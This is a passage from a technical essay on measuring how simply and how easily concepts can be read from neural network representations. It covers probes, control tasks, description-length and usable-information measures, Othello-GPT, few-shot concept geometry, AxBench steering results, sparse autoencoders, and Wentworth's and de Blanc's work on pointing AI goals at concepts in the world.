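Roughly, each hidden state identifies the input that produced it, so an unlimited map can act as a lookup table. For every possible swap, the map can turn the altered state back into one that makes the network give the required output.

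The experiments go further than the theorem, because they include networks that can't do the task. In one, the network had to judge whether two pairs of inputs matched, meaning that both pairs were equal or both were unequal. With a flexible non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% accuracy on a small network with random weights. In another, a sentence introduces two people and says that one gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters against an algorithm with one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. The accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size, including the two smallest, which never learn the task even with full training.

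Sutter and colleagues suggest testing a map on new cases. The perfect map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, and maps they trained on some names had low accuracy on others. But the same maps did well on unseen sentences made from familiar names, so new cases can fail to reveal overfitting if they reuse names from training.

Another answer is to return to linear maps. The largest Pythia model gained the ability being studied only after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed that ability, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not give a principled reason for preferring the linear result. *Parasite Features* (2026) also gives conditions under which even linear maps link causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking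 for. More flexible maps raise this risk. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

The dilemma is less damaging for DragonGod's proposal than for causal abstraction, because the proposal depends on how simple an embedding is, not only on whether one exists. The same experiments provide a measure of simplicity, the number of layers the map needs for perfect accuracy. That number fell from eight to two and then to one as the 410-million-parameter model trained. An untrained network also "contains" the variable, but only under a map that does most of the computation.

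### The ideal measure

Kolmogorov complexity gives a precise measure of an embedding's simplicity. Let r be a list of a representation's states in n situations, and c the list of a concept's values in the same situations. K(c|r) is then the length of the concept's shortest embedding. A lookup table always works, so every yes-or-no concept has an embedding of about n bits. There are 2^n such concepts but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one concept in a million has an embedding more than 20 bits shorter than the table. If "tree" has an embedding of 500 bits across a billion situations, that is an unusual property of the representation, and an arbitrary grouping is unlikely to have an embedding as short.

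No program can compute K(c|r) in general. If one could, then a short program, perhaps a few thousand bits long, could go through all the possible concepts in order, compute K for each, and print the first whose shortest embedding is longer than a million bits. But that short program would itself be an embedding of the concept, which is a contradiction. A search can still find shorter and shorter embeddings, and each gives an upper limit on K, but there is no general way to know when it has found the shortest.

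K also gives the wrong answer for encrypted representations, because it ignores running time. The rule "try every key until the result makes sense, then read the concept" is short, so an encrypted concept would count as simple under K. The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a variant that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Trying 2^128 keys then adds about 128 bits, roughly as much as writing the right key into the program. Levin's measure fits the idea of a rule that is short and quick to run. It is computable in principle, but computing it takes far too long for any concept of interest, so researchers use substitutes that take less computation.

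### Linear probes and control tasks

The most common substitute is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a concept from another model's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and turns the sums into probabilities:

p(answer | h) = softmax(Ah + b).

Here h is the vector of activations, A and b hold the probe's weights, and softmax makes the probabilities add up to one. If the probe is accurate on new cases, the embedding is simple in the sense that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to make the prediction.

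*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* defends this choice in a way that is still typical.

The 2026 paper argues that a linear probe adds little of its own, whereas a more powerful probe might solve the task by itself. Non-linear probes increased accuracy but didn't change the paper's conclusions.

Accuracy is a crude measure of simplicity, though. A rule that reads one neuron gets the same score as an equally accurate rule that needs thousands of precise weights. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the score depends on how the probe is trained, such as when training stops, and that even linear probes can do well on random tasks.

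Hewitt and Liang devised *control tasks* to expose this last problem. Their main example was tagging words with 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so a probe has to memorise the tags word by word. They defined *selectivity* as

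selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a common way to constrain probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

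This logic assumes that the representation doesn't contain the random tags, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption. Its method, which presents the task to a language model through a prompt, scored 74.48% on random tags. That score made the method look unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that a representation can itself carry the information needed for the control task. If the activations make it easy to tell words apart, even a modest probe can learn a random tag for each. Selectivity then partly measures how clearly the representation identifies words, which is unrelated to how simple its embedding of grammar is.

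Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation really encodes a property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls. The choice of control matters because random labels that ignored position would have missed this shortcut.

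### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, evaluate a probe by message length in bits instead of accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representation's states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. If the concept is easy to read from the representation, a short message is enough.

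One method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights along with whatever corrections Bob needs. The other, the *online code*, never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any compression. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the second block. They then retrain on both blocks, compress the third, and so on. With m possible labels, the total length is

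L = t₁ log₂ m + Σᵢ log₂ 1/pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one.

In an invented example, Alice sends 800 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 100 bits with either representation. With representation A, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.99 in the third and fourth, so these blocks take about 15, 3 and 6 bits. With representation B, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99, and the blocks take about 74, 64 and 6 bits. The totals are 124 bits for A and 244 for B, so this measure distinguishes the two representations even though their probes end up equally accurate.

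Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on the three layers of ELMo, the lowest of which represents each word without its context. These are their results with the online code, in thousands of bits:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
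| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode because they needed a larger probe. The variational code removes unneeded neurons during training, and the last two layers of the final probe kept 33 and 49 neurons for the real tags, against 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy ranked the two tasks in layer 0 wrongly eight times, while code length ranked them correctly every time.

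The method also separates trained from untrained networks. On a similar tagging task, a probe of layer 1 reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained ELMo and 95.7% with a version whose upper layers had random weights, but the online code was 53% longer for the random version.

Code length and selectivity can give different results for which representation has the simpler embedding. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more selective on layer 2 than on layer 1 (31.4 points versus 26.0), but Voita and Titov's codes are shorter for layer 1. Code length seems the better guide here, because layer 2's higher selectivity comes mostly from random tags being harder to learn from it, and that difficulty isn't part of DragonGod's criterion.

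With the online code, Bob can reconstruct the labels from the representation, the message and the training procedure. The length of the message plus the length of the procedure is therefore an upper bound on the ideal measure, K(c|r).

This limit may be far too high. If a representation is encrypted, a program containing the key may be short, but an ordinary probe will learn nothing, and Alice's message will be as long as if she had no representation. The total also combines the length of the reading rule with the bits needed to make up for missing information. Layer 0 has no information about context, so no rule could use it to tell whether "saw" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Voita and Titov suggest subtracting the bits that the final probe would need for the whole dataset, which leaves an estimate of the length of the rule itself. In the invented example, this gives about 112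 bits for A and 232 for B. The code also gets longer as the dataset grows, so comparisons make sense only on the same data. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) still uses the method and describes its own description-length probes in these terms.

### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin by choosing a family of readers, V, such as all linear probes or all networks of a certain size. They define the uncertainty about a concept Y that remains for the best reader in the family after it receives the representation X:

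H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[log₂ 1/f(Y|X)].

The *usable information* is the amount by which the representation reduces that uncertainty:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty of the best reader that receives no input. If V contains every possible reader, this is ordinary Shannon information.

Suppose two neurons are each on or off independently with equal probability, and the concept is whether they differ. The neurons determine the concept completely, so they carry one bit of Shannon information about it. But no weighted sum of the two does better than guessing, so the usable information for linear readers is zero. If the family also includes readers that can multiply the two activations, the usable information is one bit.

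Processing data can increase the usable information in it, but never the Shannon information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an intercepted encrypted message determines the plans it describes, but an ordinary reader can extract almost nothing from it until somebody decrypts it. For linear readers of numerical quantities, usable information is proportional to R², so the R² values reported for belief states in transformers measure usable information on a different scale. Usable information is also fairly easy to estimate, because for typical families of readers, four times as much data roughly halves the margin of error.

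Recent work uses the measure to compare what different models can extract from the same data. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold much information about something in a highly non-linear form but little that a given model can use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the common scale in bits as an advantage. It also uses a version of the measure for single cases, which is negative when a model would have predicted better without the input.

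Usable information is an incomplete measure of simplicity because it treats every probe in the chosen family as equally simple and excludes all others. With linear probes, a concept that sits in one neuron gets the same score as a concept that needs exact weights on 4,000 neurons. Testing increasingly large families and reporting the smallest that extracts nearly all the information partly solves this problem. Sutter and colleagues did something close to this with maps of one to eight layers. For DragonGod's purposes, the best available measure is probably the description length of the rule that extracts the concept, measured with several families of probes so that the result doesn't depend on one of them.

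### Black and white, mine and theirs

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

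As *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts, non-linear probes had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained model and 26.2% on an untrained one, while linear probes were close to random. The model seemed to have learned to represent the board, but in a complicated form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the complication came from how the discs were labeled. Linear probes could read the board when each disc was labeled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Adding vectors to the model's activations also changed its moves as if the discs had changed owner.

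A little algebra shows how the phrasing can matter so much. Write +1 for black and −1 for white, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then for every disc

colour = owner × turn.

If a network stores the owner and the turn along separate directions, the colour is their product, which no weighted sum of the two can produce. When each player is to move in half the positions, colour and owner agree exactly half the time. But if researchers tested only positions with black to move, colour and owner would always agree, and a linear probe would read the colour perfectly.

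The difference in program length is tiny by comparison, because a program that reads the owner needs only a rule for the turn and one multiplication to give the colour. So "black" and "mine" would have nearly equal K, even though a linear probe finds only "mine". The claim that "mine" is the more natural concept for this network therefore depends on the choice of linear readers.

One reason to take that choice seriously is that the rules for a legal move are the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "theirs". A network that stored colours would need two versions of the rules, or an extra step to convert colours into those terms. Here the concept with the simpler embedding is the one the network can reuse in more of its predictions.

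The Othello case is also a reason to be cautious about negative results. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) notes that control tasks check whether a probe's success is trustworthy, and analyzes when a probe's failure is informative. That analysis concerns statistical power, but the Othello probes would have failed even with more data because of how the researchers had phrased the concept.

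Later studies varied the network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found linear embeddings of the board even in a one-layer model, which made legal moves about 95% of the time. That model didn't use the embedding to choose its moves, but a four-layer model did. DragonGod's second criterion would count both models' embeddings, since it depends only on what a representation contains. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* tested seven types of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and claims more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

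### Why training might produce linear embeddings

The last step of a language model offers one explanation. The model gives each possible next token a score by multiplying its hidden state, h, with a vector for that token, u, and adding up the products. The probabilities depend on the scores in such a way that, for any two tokens a and b,

ln [p(a)/p(b)] = h · (u_a − u_b).

Suppose that changing the subject of a sentence from a man to a woman changes the odds of "he" against "she" from 9:1 to 1:9. The log-odds then fall by 2 ln 9, or about 4.4. The hidden state must therefore shift along the direction u_he − u_she, the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors, by the same amount in every sentence where the odds change in this way. So a concept that has a regular effect on the next token gets a linear embedding almost automatically.

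Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, proves that gradient descent finds solutions that match log-odds in this way for linear models with fixed context vectors. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) studies a simplified part of next-token prediction. It shows that gradient descent leads the token vectors to encode hidden concepts linearly when the context vectors are fixed, and that training both sets of vectors together tends to align them.

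These results are most informative about concepts that directly change the odds of particular words, and less so about concepts such as which side is winning a game, whose effect on the next token depends on everything else in the context. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) also finds that a concept's direction is less consistent across contexts in real networks than simple theories predict. It measures how well the direction for a concept in one context aligns with the direction for the same concept in another. This alignment can rise and fall during training, and in one experiment it levelled off well short of perfect. Removing non-linear operations from DINOv3, an image model, and Gemma 4, a language model, improved the alignment. This suggests that linear embeddings depend partly on the architecture, as with belief states.

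### Curved and many-sided concepts

Some concepts have a shape that a single direction can't capture. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, which is convenient for working out what day comes three days after Saturday. Two coordinates determine the day exactly. Yet the best weighted sum of them predicts the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, with an R² of only 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are neighbors on the circle but have the numbers furthest apart. A rule that uses the angle would give the number exactly. The embedding is therefore short and exact, but looks messy under a linear measure.

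How simple the embedding looks also depends on the task. A linear probe that only has to name the day would succeed, since a straight line can separate each day's point on the circle from the other six. The concept looks complicated only when the task is to place the days in a row.

Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that information can be present without being linearly readable. It describes a non-linear probe that, in several languages, recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes. Sutter and colleagues cite a series of studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

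*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is more cautious. It accepts one clear example of non-linear storage, in which small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in layered "onion" representations. It also accepts that some features in large language models need several dimensions, but these are still linear in the sense that they occupy a flat subspace. It reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model stored a variable non-linearly and used it to produce its output. A year later, *Parasite Features* describes growing evidence for representations too complex for the linear picture. It recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, along with strict checks that the pathways they find are real.

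## How to measure the ease of pointing to a concept

A concept can be easy to point to even when its embedding is complicated, if that embedding has few alternatives. A single neuron among 1,024 is a simple embedding, but it has many equally simple alternatives.

A weather model might store a million features, each a single number that a program can look up, with one that tracks storms. It might also contain four long subroutines that each combine thousands of features. One of these subroutines predicts whether the harvest will fail, and writing it out in full takes 5,000 bits. But someone with a list of the four subroutines can specify it with two bits, whereas specifying the storm feature from a list of the million features takes about 20.

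"Run subroutine 3" is also a short rule if the subroutine counts as part of the representation, but the subroutine still takes far longer to run than a lookup. Unlike simplicity, which depends on the rule itself, ease of pointing depends on how many other rules somebody might mistake for it.

### Bits and labelled examples

The number of bits needed to point to a concept is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the receiver assigns to the intended embedding before getting any instructions. With n equally likely candidates, this is log₂ n, so picking one feature from a million takes about 20 bits.

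This measure assumes that the sender knows the feature's number. Usually nobody does, so the sender has to give examples instead, such as records of past days labelled "storm" or "no storm". The difficulty of pointing to the concept is then the number of labelled examples a learner needs before it settles on the intended rule, or on one that almost always agrees with it.

How the two measures compare depends on how often the wrong features match the labels. If every wrong feature has an even chance of matching each label, each example eliminates about half of those that remain. After 25 examples, the expected number of wrong features left from the million is about 0.03. But a feature that tracks low air pressure would match the storm labels on most days, so eliminating it might take hundreds of examples.

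A standard bound from learning theory covers such close rivals. Suppose the learner writes rules in a code where no codeword is the beginning of another, and always picks the shortest rule that fits all the examples. Let K be the length of the intended rule in this code, in bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's choice will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases, as long as the number of examples, m, satisfies

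m ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

To prove the bound, we start with a rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. Its probability of fitting m random examples is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). At most 2^K rules have codewords of K bits or fewer, so the chance that any bad rule among them fits every example is at most 2^K e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound. Rules with longer codewords don't matter, because the learner would prefer the intended rule.

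Let ε and δ both be 0.05. For one feature among a million, K is about 20 bits and the bound is about 340 examples. Suppose instead that the concept is an arbitrary set of ten features, any of which counts as a "yes". There are about 2.8 × 10^53 such sets, so K is about 178 bits and the bound is about 2,500 examples. The reading rule still takes little compute, since it only checks ten numbers, but pointing to it takes over seven times as many examples. If the model already stored the combination as a single feature, the bound would again be about 340.

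The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The intended rule is one that the learner can express.
- The labels are all correct.
- The examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the later cases.
- The learner can actually find the shortest rule that fits, which may take far too much computation.

This number is also sufficient but not always necessary. A learner may need far fewer examples when the rival rules are very different from the intended one, as in the case of 25 examples. Even the full number guarantees only that the learner will agree with the intended rule on 95% of ordinary cases, so the learner may still have found a different rule. If two features differ only in situations that never occur among the examples, no number of examples will distinguish them.

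### What a child knows before hearing a word

Wentworth used the word "apple" to argue that a baby must do most of the selection among possible meanings before hearing the word, since one or two examples are enough to learn it. Measuring how easy it is to point to a concept helps show which part of this is surprising.

For a learner with no initial bias, K is 2^1,000,000 bits, one for each possible image. A neural network with a trillion 64-bit parameters can represent at most 2^(64 trillion) different rules, so its size alone limits K to 64 trillion bits. The bound for that K is still about 900 trillion examples. Any finite learner excludes almost all possible groupings of images before it has seen any data, so we learn very little about apples from this part of Wentworth's argument. We still need to explain how a learner gets from a bound of trillions of examples to needing only a couple.

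Experience without labels can do much of the narrowing of candidate concepts. A child sees thousands of objects before anyone names them, and may already have sorted them into kinds. Rare concepts also take fewer examples to identify. Suppose the child has a million candidate concepts, each of which applies to one scene in a thousand, independently of the others. When a parent says "apple", only about 1,000 wrong candidates fit the scene. After a second apple in another scene, about one wrong candidate is left, and after a third there is probably none. Each positive example provides about ten bits of information, so two or three can be enough to identify the concept.

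The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of independence. Positive examples of "apple" exclude unrelated concepts well, but they can never exclude a broader concept such as "fruit", which applies to every scene that contains an apple. To settle on "apple", the child would have to hear somebody refuse to call a pear an apple, or start with a preference for narrower concepts.

The argument shows that by the time children learn the word, they have a short list of candidate meanings or strong preferences among a long one. Artificial networks can help test whether this depends on biases peculiar to human brains, because the networks share few of those biases and researchers can control their training data.

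### The geometry of learning from a few examples

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky ran this kind of test in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (2022). They took ResNet50, an image network trained to classify 1,000 categories such as "bee" and "acorn", and kept its weights fixed. They then picked 1,000 categories it had not been trained on, such as the coati and the numbat, and checked how well a simple rule could tell each pair apart using the network's activations.

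The rule averages the activations for each animal's example pictures to get a *prototype*, then assigns a new picture to the nearer prototype. It was right 92.0% of the time with one example of each animal and 98.6% with five. The same rule scored only around 50 to 65% on raw pixels or on the activations of an untrained network, and guessing would score 50%. Networks trained without category labels also did well, so the first 1,000 labels were not essential.

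This supports the idea that most of the selection happens before anyone supplies a name. But the learner only has to choose between two animals, which is easier than a child's task of telling apples from everything else. People may also still have an advantage. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes a benchmark with fewer than ten examples per object, on which humans learned faster than the strongest convolutional networks tested.

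Choosing the nearer of two prototypes is a linear rule, so a measure that only asks whether a linear reader succeeds would score most of these concepts alike. Their pointing costs still differ, and Sorscher and colleagues derived a formula for the difference. The activations for all pictures of one concept form a cluster. When the learner has m examples each of concepts a and b, its error on new pictures of a is H(SNR), where H(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and the main terms of SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, are

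SNR = ½ [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(Dm) + O_b/m + O_a].

R_a and R_b are the radii of clusters a and b. S, the *signal*, is the squared distance between the clusters' centres, divided by R_a². D is the *dimension* of cluster a, the effective number of independent directions in which its members vary. O_a and O_b measure how far each cluster spreads along the line between the two centres.

Suppose the clusters have equal radii and no spread along that line, and that S is 0.4 and D is 50. With one example of each concept, SNR is 0.2/√0.02, or about 1.41, and the error is 8%. With five examples, the error falls below 0.1%. If D is only 10, the error is 26% with one example and 8% with five. Dividing D by five therefore raises the error exactly as much as dividing the number of examples by five.

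A concept is easier to learn from a handful of examples when its members vary in more ways. The learner compares a new picture with each example, and the picture's distance from each depends partly on chance. When the variation is spread over many independent directions, these chance differences tend to cancel out. This advantage fades as the number of examples grows, because averaging more examples also removes the noise.

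The radii matter because the prototype rule is biased against the more spread-out concept. In one pair of flowers, the rule recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. More examples reduce this bias, but they don't remove O_a, the spread of the concept along the line between the centres, so the rule can keep making mistakes however many examples it gets. A better linear rule could avoid some of these mistakes by taking the shape of the clusters into account.

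The formula also predicts errors when the embeddings come from brains. Sorscher and colleagues applied it to recordings of 168 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing, and it correctly predicted the errors of the prototype rule. With five examples, the rule was right 84% of the time, compared with 93% for ResNet50 on the same pictures. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) tested the formula on brain scans of eight people who had each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. The formula again predicted the errors with five examples very accurately.

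But St-Yves and colleagues found that the brain and artificial networks make concepts easy to learn in different ways. Accuracy improved from one region of the visual cortex to the next because the clusters moved further apart, whereas it improved in the early and middle layers of networks because the clusters gained dimensions. A concept can therefore be about equally easy to point to in two systems that arrange it differently, so its being easy to point to in both is only weak evidence that they share an embedding.

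### Pointing inside language models

A pointer should also let us use the concept, for instance to make a model pursue it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering separately on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. Each concept had 144 labelled examples, half of which contained it. For detection, a method had to score how strongly the concept was present in new texts, including some that used related words in a different sense. For steering, a method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions.

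A detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines a language model's ratings of whether the answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
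| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

The difference of means is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it, much like the line between Sorscher and colleagues' prototypes. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for both detection and steering. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small number of added weights. For detection, "prompting" means asking a language model to rate the text, and for steering it means telling the model to include the concept.

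A linear probe ranks near the top for detection but near the bottom for steering. The direction that best reveals whether a concept is present need not be one that makes the model express it. How easy it is to point to a concept therefore depends on what the pointer is for, and 144 examples may be enough to find a direction that detects the concept well but is useless as a goal. ReFT-r1 steers much better with the same number of examples, so the examples contain enough information to find a more useful direction, but the probe's training doesn't select for one.

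High detection scores are limited evidence about concepts inside Gemma. Counting words, without access to the model's activations, scores 0.914, and the difference of means scores only 0.028 higher. Much of what these methods detect may be visible in the text itself, including patterns typical of the language model that wrote the examples.

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of examples for ReFT-r1 from 6 to 144, using ten concepts. In earlier layers, both scores rose with more examples, though the trend for detection was less clear in Gemma-2-9B. Performance eventually levelled off. Producing and using all 144 examples cost less than a cent per concept. Pointers this cheap seem to be available for many concepts, at least in models that learned from human writing.

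### Dictionaries as catalogues of concepts

The two rows for dictionary features come from *sparse autoencoders*, which researchers hoped would provide a catalogue of a model's concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a larger model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the activations from those features. Each feature has its own direction in the larger model's activations. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance. After training, a language model usually describes each feature based on the texts that activate it.

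If such a catalogue were complete and its descriptions were right, pointing to a concept would take very little information. The autoencoders that Wu and colleagues used had about 16,000 features for a layer of the smaller model and about 131,000 for a layer of the larger one, so an entry number takes 14 or 17 bits, respectively. A person could also search the descriptions instead.

The problem for detection was the descriptions. A feature chosen by its description scored 0.695, but when Wu and colleagues used the 144 labelled examples to choose the best feature, the score rose to 0.917. In many cases the catalogue must have contained a usable feature with the wrong description, so the embedding existed but the description didn't point to it. These scores may even overstate how well the catalogues work, since the 500 concepts came from the catalogues' own descriptions rather than an independent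 list.

Better choices did not improve steering, where the score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Wu and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task, though they attributed at least part of the poor performance to the automatic descriptions, which tend to refer to particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that this underrates autoencoders. They labelled the features of Gemma-2-9B's autoencoders using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's words that activated the feature predicted whether the post had the tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little apparent effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best-matched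 pairs. They also chose the best steering strength for each feature.

On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as the LoRA baseline but worse than prompting. In *AxBench*, the LoRA baseline had averaged about 0.59 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 0.17 for features chosen by description. Removing the check on the features' effects made only a modest difference, so features that matched a topic well usually also influenced the model. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, because a feature can correlate with a topic without influencing the model.

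Both results can be true because the two studies addressed different questions. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and looked for its feature, while Jørgensen and Hansen started with all the features and kept those that best matched some tag. The second result shows that a dictionary contains some excellent features, but someone who wants to point to a particular concept needs to know whether one of them matches it.

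Jørgensen and Hansen say that the features are not guaranteed to be exhaustive. They also cite work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. An entry number therefore has meaning only within the dictionary it came from, and a concept with its own entry in one dictionary may have none in another.

Some concepts may not fit into a single catalogue entry. *Capsule Lens* (2026) reviews studies in which networks represented categories as polytopes (shapes with flat sides) and days and months as circles. Pointing to a circle in a catalogue of 131,000 directions might require naming two directions, which takes 33 bits instead of 17, and adding a rule for combining them. The concept may still have a simple embedding, even though pointing to it with this catalogue takes more bits.

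### Pointing to things in the world

*Natural Categories Update*, a forum post, comes close to defining a concept's naturalness by how easy it is to point to. The strong version of its hypothesis is that if people can convey a concept in a few words or pictures to someone who already knows it, the concept is a natural category that a trained network will also contain. The post's main example is textual inversion, which uses a few images to find the point in an image model's internal space that represents a particular object or style.

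One reader objected that the hard problem is to specify actual objects in the physical world, rather than pictures of them. Textual inversion can't do this, since all its examples are pictures. More pictures wouldn't help, because "tree" and "picture of a tree" fit every one of them equally well. Another reader noted that training on human data encourages networks to divide the world as people do, and expected pointing to be harder in systems that learn by exploring on their own.

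Wentworth described the underlying difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about the actual state of latent variables, such as other people's happiness, and not just about their own estimates of them. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, in the world or in another world model corresponds to these variables, and to say what "corresponds" means.

Sometimes a concept in a person's model corresponds to nothing in the world. A person might value the happiness of ghosts, and it is hard to say what a machine should do for them if there are no ghosts. Pointing to this concept may take a few bits in the person's own model, but an accurate model of the world has no embedding to point to.

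Labelled examples can also point to the wrong concept even when the intended one exists. In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they see mass graves in its news photographs, but they miss killings that the pictures don't show. The system may then learn that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. The labels depend on what people believe about each world, so a concept of how things appear to the labeller can fit the labels better than the intended concept does.

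Wentworth argues that asking people to rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures would work only if they were ideal reasoners with accurate models and unlimited computing power. People can't predict all the effects of an action, and some actions may not fit into their world models at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern one.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

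A similar problem arises when a machine replaces its world model. Suppose somebody gives a machine the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine later adopts quantum physics, its new model may not represent atoms as clearly defined objects, so the goal may no longer refer to anything in the model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis and proposes a way to resolve it in simple cases.

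De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. The agent's utility function, U, gives a value to every state of the old model. To value the states of the new model, he looks for a map, φ, that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average of U over that distribution.

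He chooses φ together with a second map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. The idea is that each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, one should be able to translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. Let Tˣ be a model's table of transition probabilities for action x, let A be its table of observation probabilities, and let the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. The maps should minimise

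Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of each table. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each observation term. The version above follows his description in words, and is the one in which the sizes of the tables match.)

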